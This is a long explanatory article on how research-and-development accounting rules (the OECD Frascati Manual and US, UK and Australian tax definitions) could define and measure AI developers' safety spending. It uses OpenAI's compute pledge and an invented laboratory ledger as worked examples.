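# Research and development accounting rules as a model for defining AI safety work

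## What AI developers claim about safety spending, and how research is counted

Research and development accounting rules are the definitions and procedures that governments, tax authorities and accountants use to decide which work counts as research and how much it cost. The oldest international set dates from 1963. Companies that build AI models sometimes state how much of their money, staff or computing goes to safety, but they have no equivalent set of agreed rules for what to count. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, while capability research aims to make them do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Many projects involve some of each, so a developer that publishes a percentage has to assign each project to one category or divide it between them. Officials who run research surveys and tax credits have spent decades on the similar problem of separating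 research from ordinary engineering, and that effort has produced many written definitions and court rulings.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-known claim about safety spending is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a research group called the Superalignment team. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, were to lead the group. It would work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI promised to dedicate to this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing capacity developers use to train, study and run AI models, and it is their largest cost.

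OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge leaves unclear which work the compute was for. Near the start of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the compute "to this effort", straight after announcing the team. Further down, it promised the same compute to the problem as a whole and said it expected "many teams to contribute". It also described the team's work as additional to its existing work to make current models safer. A reader could fairly conclude that ordinary ChatGPT safety work did not count towards the 20 percent, though OpenAI never stated this as a rule. OpenAI also planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would itself be a powerful AI system, but did not say in the announcement whether training such a system would count.

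The total amount of computing pledged is also unclear. "Secured to date" fixes the base at July 2023, so the pledge did not grow as OpenAI bought more chips. If a developer's computing grows tenfold, a fifth of the original amount is 2 percent of the new total. But many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. OpenAI did not publish the size of the base or explain whether "secured" included chips on order as well as those already running.

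OpenAI's promise also left the yearly pace unclear. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The published wording fits both of the first two readings, which differ fourfold. If the July 2023 stock is set at 100 units of capacity, the first and most generous reading gives safety 20 units every year, or 80 unit-years over the whole period, while the second gives 20 unit-years.

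OpenAI named nobody to check how it allocated its chips, set no date for a progress report, and gave no outsider the right to see the allocation.

In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn anonymously that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They described a budget that the company reassessed every quarter and a reserve of "flex" capacity for projects that came up in between. They said OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests for flex capacity, even though its total allocation was far below the promised level. One said the shortage dated from the team's beginning, while others said it had worsened after the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November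 2023. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a second account in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Altman. They had spoken to more than 100 people, according to Mother Jones (2026). The technology newsletter Tech Brew summarised their finding that the team got around 1 to 2 percent of compute, on the oldest hardware.

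This is good evidence that the team received far less than a fifth, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. On one reading that Kahn's source offered, 1 or 2 percent would go to safety in each of the first three years. The New Yorker reported that same share, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The meaning of 1 or 2 percent also depends on whether it is a share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 or in July 2023. And the promise covered more than one team, at least on the wording further down the announcement. OpenAI relied on that point when it told US senators in 2024 that it had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, and that it continued to uphold it. The 2023 text supports the claim about several teams but gives less support to the word "safety", since OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and had treated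 the safety of current models as separate work. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because OpenAI has published neither the base nor the allocations.

### Targets, duties and disclosures

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI, the paper listed the work this spending should cover. Some of that work aims to make AI systems reliable, and includes methods for supervising models that can produce false but convincing output and for understanding a model's inner workings. The rest aims to govern AI systems or limit the damage when safety fails, and includes tests for dangerous capabilities and tools to defend against AI-enabled attacks.

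The list is useful but too imprecise for two accountants to reach the same number. It includes robustness, meaning predictable behaviour in new situations, but Bengio and colleagues note that some aspects of robustness improve simply because models get larger, so part of the cost of a larger model might qualify as safety spending. It also includes methods to reduce bias and to reflect the values of different populations, which many developers would book as product quality. It is also unclear what the budget covers. Bengio and colleagues describe a third of it as comparable to the funding for capabilities, which can only be true if capabilities also take about a third, leaving another third for work that belongs to neither. Their evidence that safety lags was an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of publications concern safety, and a share of publications cannot be compared directly with a share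 of spending.

Legal duties concern procedure more than amounts spent. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having their management bodies ensure that the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and computing. The Code sets no minimum, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the risks of the particular model. In the United States, California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois require developers to review their written safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification. Developers can meet these requirements without publishing what they spend.

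AI companies voluntarily disclose little about their safety spending. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, covers nine developers and 37 indicators. None of the indicators measures how much of its own budget or compute a company devotes to safety, and the nearest one concerns support for outside researchers. In an accompanying survey, the institute asked for the approximate number of full-time technical employees on each safety team, with each person counted once under their primary team. Five of the nine companies responded: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts.

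Even full answers would have measured safety work imperfectly, because counting people by primary team puts an engineer who spends two days a week on safety entirely in one category, and a headcount leaves out compute. Most of the money figures in the index are for gifts to others. OpenAI committed 7.5 million dollars to a fund for independent alignment research created by the UK's AI Security Institute, and its foundation announced an initial 25 billion dollars for both curing disease and technical work on "AI resilience". Neither sum shows what OpenAI spends on safety in its own laboratories. The Future of Life Institute also says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Published accounts might provide better evidence, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a 2026 filing in which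 Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

### Three systems that count research

The oldest international rules for counting research were written for official statistics. In 1963 experts from member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, met at Frascati, near Rome, and agreed on a common method for surveying research. The OECD still maintains the resulting Frascati Manual, and the current edition dates from 2015. National statistical offices apply its definitions when they survey companies, universities and public laboratories. Governments use the totals to compare their country's research with that of its neighbours, or with a target such as the European Union's aim of spending 3 percent of GDP on research. If many companies report routine software maintenance as research, the country appears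 closer to its target than it is, and ministers may withdraw support too early. Measured GDP also rises slightly, because national accounts now treat research as investment. The companies usually lose nothing by misreporting, because statistical offices publish totals and keep individual replies confidential.

A research tax credit reduces a company's tax bill in proportion to spending that meets a legal definition of research. The United States introduced its federal credit in 1981, and the United Kingdom has offered research tax relief since 2000. The usual justification is that competitors copy much of what a company discovers, so companies would do too little research without support. If a credit is worth 10 percent of eligible spending and a company wrongly includes 50 million dollars of ordinary product work, the public loses 5 million dollars. If the tax authority notices, it refuses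 that part of the claim and collects the tax with interest and sometimes a penalty, and the company can take the dispute to court. If genuine research is wrongly excluded, the company loses support that the credit was intended to provide. Because both sides have money at stake, companies and tax authorities have fought over borderline cases in far more detail than statisticians needed.

Company accounts exist to show investors and lenders what a business earned in a given year, so it matters to them whether research spending is a cost of that year or buys something that will last. Under international accounting standards, a company books research as an immediate cost, but it records development spending as an asset when it can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and likely to bring in money. Under US rules, a company charges most research and development to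 the year it spends the money, with separate treatment for some software. A company that spends $100 million and spreads the cost evenly over five years reports $80 million more profit in the first year than one that charges it all at once. If a company classifies its spending wrongly, it may have to correct its published accounts, and investors who relied on them may sue. Large listed companies must also have an outside auditor examine their annual accounts.

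A developer that overstates its safety spending faces none of these consequences today. No tax authority can reclaim money from it, and the most likely penalty is bad press, as with OpenAI. Some proposals would create a tax credit for safety work, and Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum shares of compute for safety research. Either would tie money or a legal duty to the safety label, giving developers a strong reason to stretch it.

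### The example ledger

The example ledger, an invented set of accounts for a fictional laboratory, shows how broadly the safety label can be applied. In one quarter, the laboratory spends 500 million dollars on development across five projects.

| Project | Cost (million dollars) | How the cost divides |
|---|---|---|
| A. Interpretability study | 10 | All one study |
| B. Training on human preferences | 60 | 12 only for refusing harmful requests; 20 only for following instructions; 28 inseparable |
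| C. Dangerous-capability tests | 15 | 10 for routine tests; 5 for new test methods |
| D. Misuse classifier | 25 | 5 to develop; 20 to run |
| E. Flagship training run | 390 | 8 for an added safety comparison; 382 for the rest |

In project A, researchers examine a model's internal computations to find out how it arrives at its answers. In project B, people compare pairs of answers and the laboratory trains the model towards the ones they prefer, which teaches it both to refuse harmful requests and to be more helpful. Before release, staff in project C test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Project D is a second, smaller model that screens users' requests and blocks attempts at misuse. In project E, the laboratory trains its next main model and adds a comparison to the run solely to answer a safety question.

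If the laboratory labels projects A to D as safety, its safety spending is 110 million dollars out of 500 million. It could then truthfully announce that, by its own definition, 22 percent of its development spending goes to safety.

Other existing definitions give very different results. OpenAI's 2023 promise concerned superintelligence alignment, and the same announcement described training on human feedback, the technique in project B, as a method that would not scale to systems smarter than people. Under that definition, project A would probably count and B, C and D perhaps would not, which leaves 2 percent. The Future of Life Institute's survey separated forward-looking research from immediate product safety. It gave training on human feedback and safety classifiers as examples of product safety, so B and D would not count. It listed dangerous-capability evaluations as technical safety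 research, so C would count. Projects A and C together come to 25 million dollars, or 5 percent.

The list by Bengio and colleagues covers A and C by name and arguably D, as a defence against misuse. Together these come to 50 million dollars, or 10 percent. Adding the 12 million dollars that B spends only on refusals would raise the share to 12.4 percent, and adding all of B would bring it back to 22 percent. None of these definitions includes a rule for the 28 million dollars in B that nobody can separate.

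Even the generous count falls about 57 million dollars short of the third that has been called for. The laboratory could close the gap by doing more safety research, or it could leave its work unchanged and count about a seventh of the flagship training run as safety spending, on the grounds that it makes the new model more reliable and therefore safer.

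## Novelty and uncertainty: which activities count as research

The example laboratory reached 22 percent partly by counting 20 million dollars for running a classifier and 10 million for repeating established tests. Both activities reduce harm, but it is far from clear that either is research. Survey statisticians and tax officials decide whether work is research before they consider its purpose. They check whether it aims at knowledge that does not yet exist and whether its result is uncertain at the start. The OECD, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have each written a definition along these lines, but the definitions differ on several points that matter for safety work.

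### Frascati's five criteria

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* defines research and development as creative and systematic work undertaken to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. This covers basic research, which has no particular application in view; applied research, which aims at a practical objective; and experimental development, which draws on existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes and adds to that knowledge. To qualify, an activity must meet five criteria: it must be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

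The OECD judges the novelty of a company's project against what the industry already knows, and the findings must be new to the business and not already in use in the industry. A project to find the internal computations that distinguish a model's honest mistakes from its deliberate falsehoods would be novel if nobody had a working method for finding them. Rebuilding a rival's published interpretability tool so that staff learn to use it would not be novel, because the OECD excludes copying, imitation and reverse engineering. Repeating an experiment can qualify if the project finds discrepancies in the original result.

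Creative work pursues original ideas, which excludes routine changes but not new methods for routine tasks. The OECD's example is data processing, which is research only if the project develops new ways of processing data. Devising an automatic method for finding dangerous material in training data would therefore count, while paying more people to label such material under an existing guide would not. The OECD also treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires every project to include a researcher. OpenAI's planned automated alignment researcher would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Experiments that an AI system chose and ran alone would fall outside the 2015 wording, though they would probably qualify if one human researcher directed them.

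A project can be uncertain in its outcome, or in the time and money needed to reach it. Work on a new training method is uncertain when nobody can say in advance whether the method will lead a model to report its own errors even if hiding them would earn a better score. Applying a refusal-training recipe that worked on three earlier models to a fourth of the same design is not uncertain if the staff have good reason to expect the same result. The uncertainty criterion excludes little on its own, because few software projects finish on time and on budget.

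The work also has to be systematic, with a plan, a budget, and records of the process and outcome. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, meets this criterion when testers follow a protocol and log each attempt. If an engineer spends an afternoon provoking the model and writes nothing down, her work does not meet the criterion, even if she finds something important.

The last criterion, transferability or reproducibility, requires researchers to record their results in a form that others could use. A company may keep the record secret as long as its own researchers can work from it. Failed experiments also count, so an internal report, with code, on a training method that did not make a model more honest would meet the criterion. A specialist's knack for rewording instructions until a model behaves as intended would not, because she has not written it down.

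### Three tax definitions

Section 41 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, the US federal tax statute, contains the American definition. Auditors at the IRS, the federal tax authority, break it into four tests:

1. The spending must be of a kind that the tax code treats as research expenditure.
2. The company must be trying to discover information that is technological in nature, meaning that the work relies on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.
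3. The company must intend to use the information in a new or improved "business component", such as a product, process, piece of software or technique that it sells or uses in its business.
4. Substantially all of the activities, which the regulation sets at 80 percent, must form part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

Under the federal regulation *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, available online in the eCFR, uncertainty exists when the information available to a company does not establish whether it can develop a component, how to do so, or what the right design is. The company does not have to go beyond what skilled professionals in the field already know. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that wants to spread web traffic across several servers picks a standard method without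 testing any alternatives, and its work does not qualify. In another, a company finds that existing methods cannot handle its volatile traffic, so it designs several new algorithms and tests them systematically, and its work qualifies. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that buys a safety filter after comparing vendors' products has not done research, because the regulation does not count comparing products on the market as experimentation.

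The American rules on which research qualifies for the tax credit have changed over time. In January 2001 the Treasury issued a "discovery test", under which research qualified only if it advanced the state of knowledge in its field. The IRS proposed dropping the test later that year, as Tax Notes reported in *IRS Issues Proposed Research Credit Regs* (2001), and the final regulations generally followed that proposal. An old edition of the Code of Federal Regulations also excluded comparisons made only to find the right design, if the company already knew it could build the component and how. The current regulation accepts uncertainty about design alone. A laboratory choosing between three classifier designs that it knew how to build would have failed under the old wording and could pass today.

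The British definition is in HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023), a page of the tax authority's manual that reproduces the government's guidelines. A project has to seek an advance in the overall knowledge or capability of a field of science or technology, not just in the company's own knowledge. It has to do so by resolving uncertainty that a competent professional in the field could not readily resolve. Work that a rival has already done still counts if the rival kept the details secret. The guidelines exclude "improvements, optimisations and fine-tuning" that leave the underlying technology materially unchanged. Fine-tuning in the AI sense, meaning further training of an existing model, can still qualify if nobody could readily work out how to get the desired behaviour from it.

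Australia has the most prescriptive test of the four. The Australian Government (2011) set out to reward companies for conducting scientific experiments to generate new knowledge. A "core" research activity is an experiment whose outcome nobody can know in advance from current knowledge, information or experience. The company must proceed from a hypothesis through experiment, observation and evaluation to logical conclusions. Other work counts only as a "supporting" activity, and it must be directly related to a core one. In *Royal Wins Pty Ltd and Innovation and Science Australia* (2020), the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, restated that a company with no core activities cannot have supporting ones.

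A dispute over a customised basketball shoe shows how strictly Australian officials and judges apply this. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal found no evidence of why the effects of the modifications could not have been known beforehand. According to Grant Thornton's *Fresh Administrative Appeals Tribunal decision on R&D activities*, the tribunal concluded that the company had adapted existing knowledge to suit one person's preferences or requirements. The Federal Court dismissed the company's appeal in *Active Sports Management Pty Ltd v Industry Innovation and Science Australia* (2024). A laboratory that adjusts its model's refusal rate to suit one large customer would be in a similar position.

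| | Frascati Manual | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compared with what | Knowledge in the industry | Information available to the company | Knowledge the whole field has or can readily deduce | Current knowledge, information or experience |
| What must be uncertain | Outcome, cost or time | Whether it can be done, how, or the right design | Whether it is possible, or how to do it in practice | Outcome of the experiment |
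| Method | Plan, budget and records | Evaluation of alternatives | A method or plan | Hypothesis, experiment, observation, evaluation, conclusion |
| Intended business use | Not necessary | Necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Routine testing | Excluded | Excluded if for quality control | Counts only as part of resolving an uncertainty | Excluded from core activities |
| Social science | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded from core activities |
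| Complying with the law | Routine compliance excluded | No general exclusion | No general exclusion | Excluded from core activities |

All four definitions require a search for something not yet known, and all four exclude routine work in some form. They differ most on who must lack the knowledge. For example, a small developer might want a classifier to catch requests for weapons advice in 40 languages. Larger rivals have published methods for this, but the developer does not know which design will suit its own model. If it tests several designs systematically, the American rule probably allows the claim. The British rule excludes the work if a competent professional could readily work out the answer from the published methods, and Frascati excludes it if the industry already uses the methods.

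Under the field-wide standard, a laboratory that adopts a good safety method that another laboratory has published is not doing research, although the public gains from every adoption. If the laboratory that developed the method keeps it secret, each rival that has to reinvent it can count the cost as research under the British rule. A measure of safety work built on that rule would therefore record more research in an industry that shared less.

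The requirement of a business use is a problem for the most basic safety research. The interpretability study in project A might produce understanding but nothing the laboratory could sell. The study meets the Frascati and British definitions if its aim is new knowledge about how models work. But to claim the American credit, the laboratory would have to show that it intended to use the findings in a product or in a technique for its own business.

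### From prototype to product

The OECD stops counting a project as research once its novelty and uncertainty run out. The design, construction and testing of a prototype count as long as the main aim is further improvement. Research ends once the makers have finished the changes that testing showed to be necessary and the prototype has passed its tests. Extra copies do not count, even if research staff build them, and neither do pre-production units built to obtain a legal or technical certificate.

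A pilot plant is a trial factory that engineers build to learn how a process behaves. The OECD counts building and operating one as research while the main purpose is to test hypotheses and collect engineering data, even, in principle, if the plant sells its output. Once the plant switches to normal commercial production, it no longer counts, even if the company still calls it a pilot plant. The safety classifier in project D could go through the same stages. It resembles a pilot plant while it examines live requests and records its verdicts without blocking anything, so that engineers can study its errors, and a working factory once it blocks requests as part of the ordinary service.

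The OECD counts only part of trial production, the first full-scale manufacture of a new product, as R&D. Full-scale testing counts if it leads to further design and engineering, but the first units of a mass-production run are not prototypes. Adjusting automatic welding equipment for maximum speed does not count. By analogy, adjusting a finished classifier to answer faster would not count either. Problems that appear after the handover to production can lead to more research, which the OECD calls "feedback" R&D. It distinguishes this from trouble-shooting, which usually means finding faults and making minor modifications.

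A software project qualifies only if it depends on a scientific or technological advance and aims to resolve an uncertainty systematically. Developing new encryption or security techniques counts, but using standard methods for encryption and security checks does not. The OECD also excludes routine debugging, unless it takes place before experimental development ends.

The British guidelines are more explicit about when research ends. Research begins when work to resolve the uncertainty starts, and ends when the uncertainty is resolved or the work stops. In practice it ends when the company has written down the knowledge in a form that a competent professional can use, or has produced a prototype with all the functional characteristics of the final product. The guidelines give the example of a company developing a DVD player. Its initial market research does not count, but planning and testing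 that address technical uncertainties do, up to the final working prototype. Giving copies to consumers to test their reactions does not count. If some consumers then complain about noise, fixing it with a routine adjustment does not count either, but research starts again if the fix involves new technical uncertainty.

The British rule supports the ledger's split for project D. Development, at 5 million dollars, ends when the laboratory has a classifier that works as intended. The other 20 million pays for computing and staff to run the classifier, and perhaps to retrain it each week by the same method on new examples of misuse. If attackers find a way round it that no known method can stop, work on a new defence would be research. The American statute is narrower here, because it excludes research after commercial production of a component begins, and the regulation puts debugging in that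 category. The laboratory would probably have to present the new defence as an improved component with uncertainties of its own.

### The comparison with clinical trials

Drug trials are the closest official precedent for testing an AI model before release. A company gives a new drug to human volunteers under a fixed protocol to find out whether it is safe and effective. The first three of the four standard phases take place before the authorities permit manufacture, and the OECD by convention treats them as research for international comparison. Phase 4 trials take place after approval and count as research only if they lead to a further scientific or technological advance.

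US rules draw a similar line in a different way. Further testing of an approved drug can qualify if the company is trying to establish something new that would need regulatory approval, such as a new use or dosage. Retesting the drug for its approved use is not treated the same way.

A trial may also count as research even if someone else paid for it. Swanson Reed, an R&D tax adviser, describes the question in *JLSP and Innovation Australia* (2016) as whether drug trials that a company ran under contract had the purpose of generating new knowledge. The government body had refused to accept the trials as core research, but the tribunal ruled that they were, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Talking Tax*. An outside firm that tests AI models for a developer might make the same argument.

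The comparison gives the laboratory a good case for counting more of project C as research. Its staff may use a standard set of tests, but a new model, like a new drug, is unfamiliar, and nobody knows for certain what it can help people do. The OECD treats blood tests similarly. They are routine in ordinary medical checks, but a special programme of the same tests on patients taking a new drug is research. In the UK, too, routine methods count when they help to resolve a genuine uncertainty, so an old test used as a measurement in a new experiment is part of that experiment.

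However, the OECD includes the first three phases of clinical trials by convention, and it excludes routine tests even when research staff carry them out. Laboratories often update their models, and repeating the same tests on each small update, mainly to confirm that nothing has changed, is more like checking batches of an approved drug than running a trial of a new one. A sensible rule would count the first full round of tests on a substantially new model, and later rounds only if the developer had added something that made the old results unreliable, such as letting the model operate a computer. In the ledger, the 10 million dollars for routine tests pays for repeated checks, so it is excluded, while the 5 million for inventing new tests remains. The OECD counts the development of new testing methods even in laboratories that mainly do standard testing. Under the British guidelines, research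 to devise new scientific or technological testing methods can qualify as an indirect activity where it is not research in its own right.

### Quality control, social science and legal compliance

Each tax authority also excludes certain activities, however its main test is worded. The US list includes routine data collection and "routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control". In the regulation's example, a manufacturer changes the colour of its product and needs new nozzles for its paint sprayers. The maker of the sprayers tells it which nozzle to use, and the manufacturer tests the nozzles to see whether they work as specified. This testing compares a product with a known standard and resolves no uncertainty about design. An AI laboratory does much the same when it checks whether each new version of its model still refuses a fixed list of harmful requests.

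Excluding social science is a more serious loss for AI safety. The OECD counts it as research, but all three countries leave it out of their central definitions. The British guidelines define science as the systematic study of the physical and material universe, which excludes economics. Mathematics has qualified in its own right since April 2023. In a worked example in the 2004 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, an insurer's research on pricing, demand and expected death rates counts as social science.

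A similar rule for safety research would exclude studies of how people come to trust a model too much, whether a model can change their political views, and how well human supervisors notice its errors. It would also exclude much of the governance research on the list by Bengio and colleagues. The example ledger has no such project, so its total would not change. A safety definition should follow the OECD and give developers credit for this research, because many of the harms that AI safety researchers study depend on how people behave.

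Australia also excludes from core research any activity associated with complying with statutory requirements or standards, including routine testing and analysis of materials, components, products and processes, according to the list on AustLII, a legal database. Under the American regulation, by contrast, work prompted by a legal requirement can still qualify. In one of the regulation's examples, a car maker redesigns a hood and its airflow in response to mandatory fuel-economy rules. The work qualifies because the engineers do not know how to design the lower hood.

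The Australian exclusion would make safety figures hard to compare over time. Each new law requiring developers to test their models would remove existing work from the count, so a laboratory's reported spending would fall while its work stayed the same. The exclusion might even apply to the 5 million dollars for inventing new tests, if the laboratory needed those tests to meet a legal duty. The exclusion makes more sense for a subsidy, because a government may not want to pay companies for obeying the law. Readers of a safety spending claim may also want to know how much of the work is voluntary, but a developer could state that separately and still count compulsory research as research.

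### The ledger under a research test

If the laboratory removes the 10 million dollars of routine tests and the 20 million spent running classifiers, its safety spending falls from 110 million to 80 million. The same 30 million should also come out of the total, which should now contain only research and development. The safety share is then 80 of 470 million, or 17 percent. Leaving the 30 million in the total would give 16 percent. If the routine tests were counted in both figures, by analogy with clinical trials, the share would be 90 of 480 million, or just under 19 percent.

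These figures all assume that the flagship training run is research. Supporters of this assumption could argue that a full-scale run often reveals behaviour that engineers did not see in smaller models, and that they keep changing the design in response. A sceptical accountant could reply that the laboratory had already settled the recipe and was manufacturing its product. The OECD accepts that in aerospace, where similar disputes arise, the cut-off is hard to define and requires "engineering judgement". Excluding the 382 million dollars of ordinary training costs would shrink the research total to 88 million and raise the safety share to 91 percent. A strict definition of research can therefore make a developer look far more devoted to safety than a loose one, so readers need to know how the developer classified its largest training runs.

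### Safety work that is not research

Research definitions leave out much of the work that prevents harm. Staff who watch for misuse, respond to incidents and repeat tests after each update often use known methods, as they should. In the ledger, this work makes up 30 of the 110 million dollars that the laboratory first called safety, or 27 percent. Excluding it undercounts safety work and creates a bad incentive. The laboratory could switch off its classifier, save 20 million dollars, and still report 17 percent. If it spent the savings on a new interpretability study, its share would rise to 100 of 490 million dollars, or 20 percent, even though it no longer screened users' requests.

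Some of this work can still qualify as research. An incident investigation becomes research if it uncovers a problem that known methods cannot solve, and the OECD advises statisticians to separate out and count the research done by institutions whose main work is something else. But most monitoring will never uncover such a problem, and broadening the definition to include it would weaken the only test that keeps ordinary product work out of the research total.

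A better solution is to report routine safety work on a separate line. The laboratory would report 80 million dollars for safety research and 30 million for safety operations, and readers could see whether it had cut one to increase the other. The OECD already does something comparable. It treats research as one of several innovation activities, alongside training, marketing and equipment purchases, and has a separate manual for measuring innovation, so companies can report useful work without calling it research.

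The operations line would need its own definition, because a developer could try to include spam filtering, fraud prevention or ordinary computer security in it. The amount spent would also be a poor measure of diligence. A classifier costs more to run as it screens more requests, so if the laboratory's traffic doubled, the 20 million dollars might become 40 million with no improvement in protection. Readers would learn more about this work from the share of requests screened, the number of releases tested and the time taken to deal with incidents.

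## Purpose: telling safety research from capability research

After the research test, the example laboratory still reports 80 million dollars of safety research, and 60 million of that is project B, in which it trains a model on human preferences. Much of project B probably qualifies as research, because nobody can predict how a new model will respond to a new training method. But 20 million dollars of it goes only towards making the model follow instructions better, which is a large part of what customers pay for. The uncertainty test cannot remove that 20 million, because officials who apply it check whether the company could have known the answer beforehand and have no reason to check why the company wanted it.

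The American credit comes closest to a test of purpose, but almost any technical improvement counts as better function, performance, reliability or quality. A laboratory can claim that training its model to refuse requests for weapons advice improves reliability and that training it to write longer programs improves performance, and get the same credit per dollar for both. Governments had little reason to distinguish between the two, because they subsidise research on the grounds that competitors copy it, and competitors can copy a safer model as easily as a faster one.

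### How governments sort research by objective

The Frascati Manual contains a purpose test, but it applies to government budgets, not to companies. The OECD asks governments to report their research budgets divided among 14 socio-economic objectives, such as health, energy, environment, agriculture, industrial production and defence. Research with no particular objective goes under the general advancement of knowledge.

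The OECD separates the purpose of research from its content. In its example, a defence ministry pays to develop fuel cells that can supply power in remote, hostile places. The OECD classifies the project under defence because that is its purpose, although a classification by content would put it under energy. The OECD prefers purpose because the figures exist to document what governments are trying to achieve. But if a defence ministry pays for civil research on weather or health, that money goes under the civil objective.

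Many programmes have several aims. A government might pay for a new aircraft mainly for military reasons, but also to help its aerospace industry export and to produce spin-offs for civil aviation. It can record all three aims in its own system, but in reports to international organisations it enters the whole sum under the primary objective. The OECD also lets countries record a secondary objective, but warns that comparisons between objectives may then overlook the overlap. Officials are supposed to classify spending at whatever level best reflects the funder's aims, which may be a single project or an agency's entire research budget.

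This method is easy to apply, and the totals add up, but it leaves out smaller aims. If the laboratory enters project B as one item, all 60 million dollars must go to either safety or capability. An outsider might choose capability, since 20 million clearly serves instruction following and only 12 million clearly serves refusals, and the safety total would then omit the 12 million. The laboratory could instead count all 60 million as safety by saying that its primary objective is a model that behaves as people want, and nothing in the ledger would disprove that claim.

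Governments can classify research this way because a ministry usually has to explain its spending in a budget that parliament approves. An AI developer funds its own research, carries it out, chooses the label and publishes the percentage. The OECD notes that the funder and the performer of a project can see its objectives quite differently, and this could happen within a company too. Executives might pay for an interpretability study because it helps engineers find faults in products, while the researchers regard it as safety work.

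Even long-established objectives have awkward boundaries. The environment category covers research on monitoring, preventing and controlling pollution, so officials can define research by the harm it reduces when the harm is familiar. Energy is harder to define, since the OECD includes research on energy efficiency but places vehicle engines under industrial production, although a better engine saves fuel. The International Energy Agency publishes its own figures, which also include demonstration projects and state-owned companies, so a country can have two official totals for energy research.

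### Proposed definitions of AI safety research

Several recent proposals define safety research by subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has proposed a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. In March 2025 the group began pressing Republicans in Congress to include the credit in that year's reconciliation package, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The law that Congress passed that July instead restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs, whether or not the research concerns safety.

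Americans for Responsible Innovation's memo *AI Security Tax Incentive*, which sets out the credit, lists eight qualifying areas. The summary here uses the slightly different wording in Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explanation published by the same group.

| Area | Qualifying work | What might fit from project B |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised access | Training refusals to withstand deliberate attacks |
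| AI alignment | Ensuring that AI systems align with human values | All 60 million dollars |
| Transparency | Interpretability and explainability | None |
| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management | None |
| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | None |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | The 12 million for refusals |
| Fairness | Ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits | Following instructions in less common languages |
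| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | The 20 million for instructions |

All of Project B qualifies under alignment alone, because AI training usually uses human preferences as a stand-in for human values. Some other areas also extend well into product development. The memo defined fairness as identifying and reducing discriminatory outcomes. Under Haykel's wording, a developer could count the cost of making its model perform as well in Swahili as in English. That work would be valuable but would mostly make the model more capable.

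The proposal sets conditions beyond the subject list. A developer must publish its findings, though it may redact them for security reasons, and the authorities would set standards for what it has to publish. It must keep a public framework describing how it assesses risks and what it will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. It must spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult other agencies on definitions. The memo recommends that the credit expire after ten years.

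The spending condition would produce odd results under Haykel's arithmetic. In his example, a developer with 40 million dollars of qualifying spending receives 25 percent of the whole sum, or 10 million, not just 25 percent of the increase. If the developer had also spent 40 million the year before, it would receive nothing, but raising its spending to 41 million would bring in 10.25 million dollars of credit for one million of new research. The condition could also reward relabeling existing work. A laboratory that counted only its 12 million dollars of refusal training last year and all of project B this year would show an increase of 48 million without doing anything new, unless officials recalculated last year's figure under the same definition.

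The value of the credit is unclear too. Haykel calls the 10 million dollars a "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. The OECD distinguishes tax credits, which reduce the tax itself, from allowances and exemptions, which reduce taxable income. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, exempting 10 million dollars of income saves 2.1 million, while a credit of 10 million saves the full amount. If the credit works as its name suggests, project B would earn the laboratory 15 million dollars in total but only 3 million for refusals alone, so the other 48 million dollars of spending would save it 12 million in tax.

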